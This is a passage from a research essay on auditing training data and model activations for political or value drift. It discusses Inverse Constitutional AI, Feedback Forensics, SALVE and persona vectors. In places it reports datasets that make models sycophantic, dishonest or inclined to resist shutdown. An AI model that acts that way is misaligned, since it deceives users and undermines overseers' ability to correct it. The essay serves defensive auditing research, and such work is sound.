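People with different politics should label a sample of answers from every arm without knowing which arm each came from. The developer can then check whether the classifier makes the same mistakes in all the arms. A second classifier from another company is cheaper than human labelers but may share the first one's bias.

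A rewriting method that Bharadwaj and colleagues used to study judges could also test the classifier. They had a model rewrite each answer to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites keeps the side effects of rewriting from being counted as effects of the feature. If the feature were stance, a fair classifier would recognise support and opposition equally well.

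### Auditing the data before training

Training dozens of models is expensive, and a developer can find some problems in the data before training any. Bhatia and colleagues measured stances in their datasets by searching for examples close in meaning to their test questions and having GPT-4o classify them. This method finds openly stated opinions on the chosen topics but misses a slant in examples about anything else.

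A simple count of preference pairs shows the direction of the value gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 2,500 pairs and, for each feature, looked at those where only one answer had it. When the feature was jargon, people had chosen the answer with it 54.4% of the time. A developer could similarly count how often a supportive answer beats one that isn't. A result far from 50% on one topic would be a warning.

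Counting works only if the developer knows what to count. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to look for the unwritten rules behind a set of labels. A language model reads each pair of answers with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the program keeps the principles that best predict the real labels.

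The researchers tested the principles by giving them to a model and asking it to label new pairs. The hardest test used human preferences with every label reversed, so that the model's default preferences would lead to wrong answers. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time without the principles and 66% of the time with principles derived from 65 pairs. In a larger version with 324 pairs, agreement rose from 34% to 61%.

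The method can detect preferences that matter for value drift. One candidate principle was to choose the answer that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information". In PRISM, a dataset that focuses on controversial subjects, the principle applied to 46% of pairs and matched people's choice in 58% of those. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, it applied to 10% of pairs and matched people's choice in 41% of those. Training on PRISM could therefore make a model more neutral, while training on the Chatbot Arena data could make it less neutral.

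This method has two problems with deliberation data. By default, it discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, so it could miss a preference about immigration in a general dataset. Its results are also hard to validate when a model supplied the labels, because a similar model can reproduce those labels without being given any principles. The researchers also stress that a principle that predicts the labels may not be the reason for them.

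*Feedback Forensics* measures chosen traits more precisely. A model marks which answer in each pair shows more of a trait, and the program compares those marks with the labels:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{p_o - 0.5}{0.5} \times \text{relevance}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the marks and labels agree, and relevance is the share of pairs where the two answers differ in the trait. If the answers in 20% of pairs differ in support for immigration, and the more supportive answer wins 70% of those pairs, the strength is $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$.

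Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues applied this to 10,000 conversations that both people and GPT-4 Turbo had labelled. The model preferred formal language and longer answers slightly more strongly than people did. The strength of the preference for formal language was 0.17 in the model's labels and 0.10 to 0.13 in the human labels. For longer answers, it was 0.38 in the model's labels and 0.30 to 0.37 in the human labels. Making the same comparison for political stance would take little work and give an early indication of what the arm with a different judge might show.

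A developer can also test the models that wrote the answers. Blank, Ying and colleagues measured how often the model that wrote the chosen answers gave in to users, then divided that rate by the rate for the model that wrote the rejected answers. The logarithm of this ratio explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy between student models. In a debate between copies of one model, the two rates are equal and the logarithm is zero, so any shift would have to come from which answers won.

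Simply reading the data is less reliable. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) generated 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but cause unexpected behaviour. Training on one set of everyday questions and answers produced a model that apologised repeatedly when criticised. In 63% of attempts, machine learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets correctly named a behaviour the data caused, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86%, partly because it often chose "resists shutdown", a side effect of many of the datasets.

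The search selected datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so these figures do not show how common side effects are in ordinary data. Some effects did not reappear when the researchers trained on the same data again, which is another reason to use several seeds. But such effects do occur in practice. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

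### Recovering a hidden trait with SALVE

None of these audits would reliably detect subliminal learning, in which the data contains no visible trace of the trait. SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), the method by Hu and colleagues, looks for a system prompt that would make a model write the dataset. The idea follows from how well a candidate prompt $s$ predicts answers that a teacher wrote under a hidden prompt $s^*$. Averaged over the questions $x$, the prediction error is

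$$\mathcal{L}(s) = H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

The first term measures the randomness of the teacher's answers and is the same for every candidate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the candidate gives the same answer probabilities as the hidden prompt. A perfect search would therefore find the teacher's prompt. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered answers from the same model, and trying every possible prompt is impossible, so SALVE approximates the search in three steps:

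1. It freezes the model and puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go. Training adjusts these vectors, a *soft prompt*, until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into readable text.
3. It builds the final description one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, the model proposes 16 next sentences for each of the four best partial descriptions. SALVE tests every candidate as a real system prompt on 256 training examples and keeps the best four.

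Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from teacher models prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. When the recovered prompts were used as system prompts, the model named the right animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the teachers' own prompts. An earlier method that also turns a soft prompt into text succeeded in 17 runs, and seven other search methods never named the animal. The soft prompt and its translation into text therefore matter more here than the sentence-by-sentence search.

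They then applied SALVE to preference pairs selected to make models sycophantic or misaligned. An auditing model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training would change a model, and a judge checked whether any guess was right. For almost all five student models, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which the auditor guessed the trait. Prompts recovered from random subsets of the same collection almost always scored near zero, so the auditor was not just guessing common faults.

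The descriptions can also contain invented details. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy data included a promise of compliments and a warning that the speaker was "very judgmental about carbs". A single prompt may describe only the most obvious effect of a dataset, and the researchers deliberately put a trait in every dataset in the main tests.

Real debates have no single hidden prompt, and SALVE's description might only be that the answers are careful and well organised. Running SALVE on both the debates and the single-author answers would help, since a political description that appeared only for the debates would be worth investigating. That difference still would not prove that training causes drift, because SALVE can recover traits that student models do not pick up.

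### Looking for drift inside the model

Other methods use a model's activations. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) uses them to predict side effects before training. It runs the model over the dataset without training it, summarises the activations, and adds that summary to the model's activations while the model answers test questions. If the answers change, training on the data might change them too. A developer could do this for the debates and the single-author answers, and use the results to decide which topics to test most thoroughly.

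A developer can track a trait during training with a *persona vector*, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to that trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these directions form early in pretraining, and that adding a direction from an early checkpoint to the activations of a later, post-trained model still strengthened the trait. A developer could therefore choose a direction before the experiment and measure each checkpoint's activations along it. Directions for political stances may be less stable than those for broad personality traits.

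Movement along a direction in a model's activations is easy to misread. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 versions of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned for a different trait. A shift common to all of them made up about half the size of each model's change in activations, and every pair of models had moved in partly the same direction. Even after the researchers removed this shift, traits that were opposites in behaviour did not appear as opposites in the activations. A model trained to support immigration and one trained to oppose it might likewise have similar activations, so a developer should not use activations alone to infer which way a model has moved politically.

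Some methods require no guess about what has changed. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to words before and after fine-tuning, and collects the words that became more likely. These words can reveal the purpose of the training even when the text is unrelated to it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translates differences in activations into sentences, using only neutral prompts so that their wording cannot hint at what changed.

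Most of the successes involve narrow training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that an AI agent could identify the purpose of such training even when the comparison also included all the changes from ordinary post-training. Training on debates about hundreds of subjects would probably leave a fainter trace. How researchers produce the data also affects how easily a trait can be detected. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that regenerating the data for the same trait with a different procedure made it consistently harder to read from the model's internals.

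The tools can also create apparent differences. A *crosscoder* learns one list of features for two models and identifies those that only one model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that crosscoder training favours shared features, so a feature unique to one model tends to be included only if it is active often. In an artificial test with 700 known features, this distortion appeared when the list had 1,024 entries. It disappeared with 4,096 entries and 450 features.

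The results also depend on the comparison model. *The Model Organism Lottery* compares trained models both with their common ancestor and with a sibling that had the same post-training on reshuffled data. For deliberation data, the natural sibling is the model trained on single-author answers. Comparing the debate-trained model with that sibling should cancel much of the shift that any fine-tuning causes. Comparing two models trained on the same single-author answers with different seeds would show how much of the remaining difference is due to chance.
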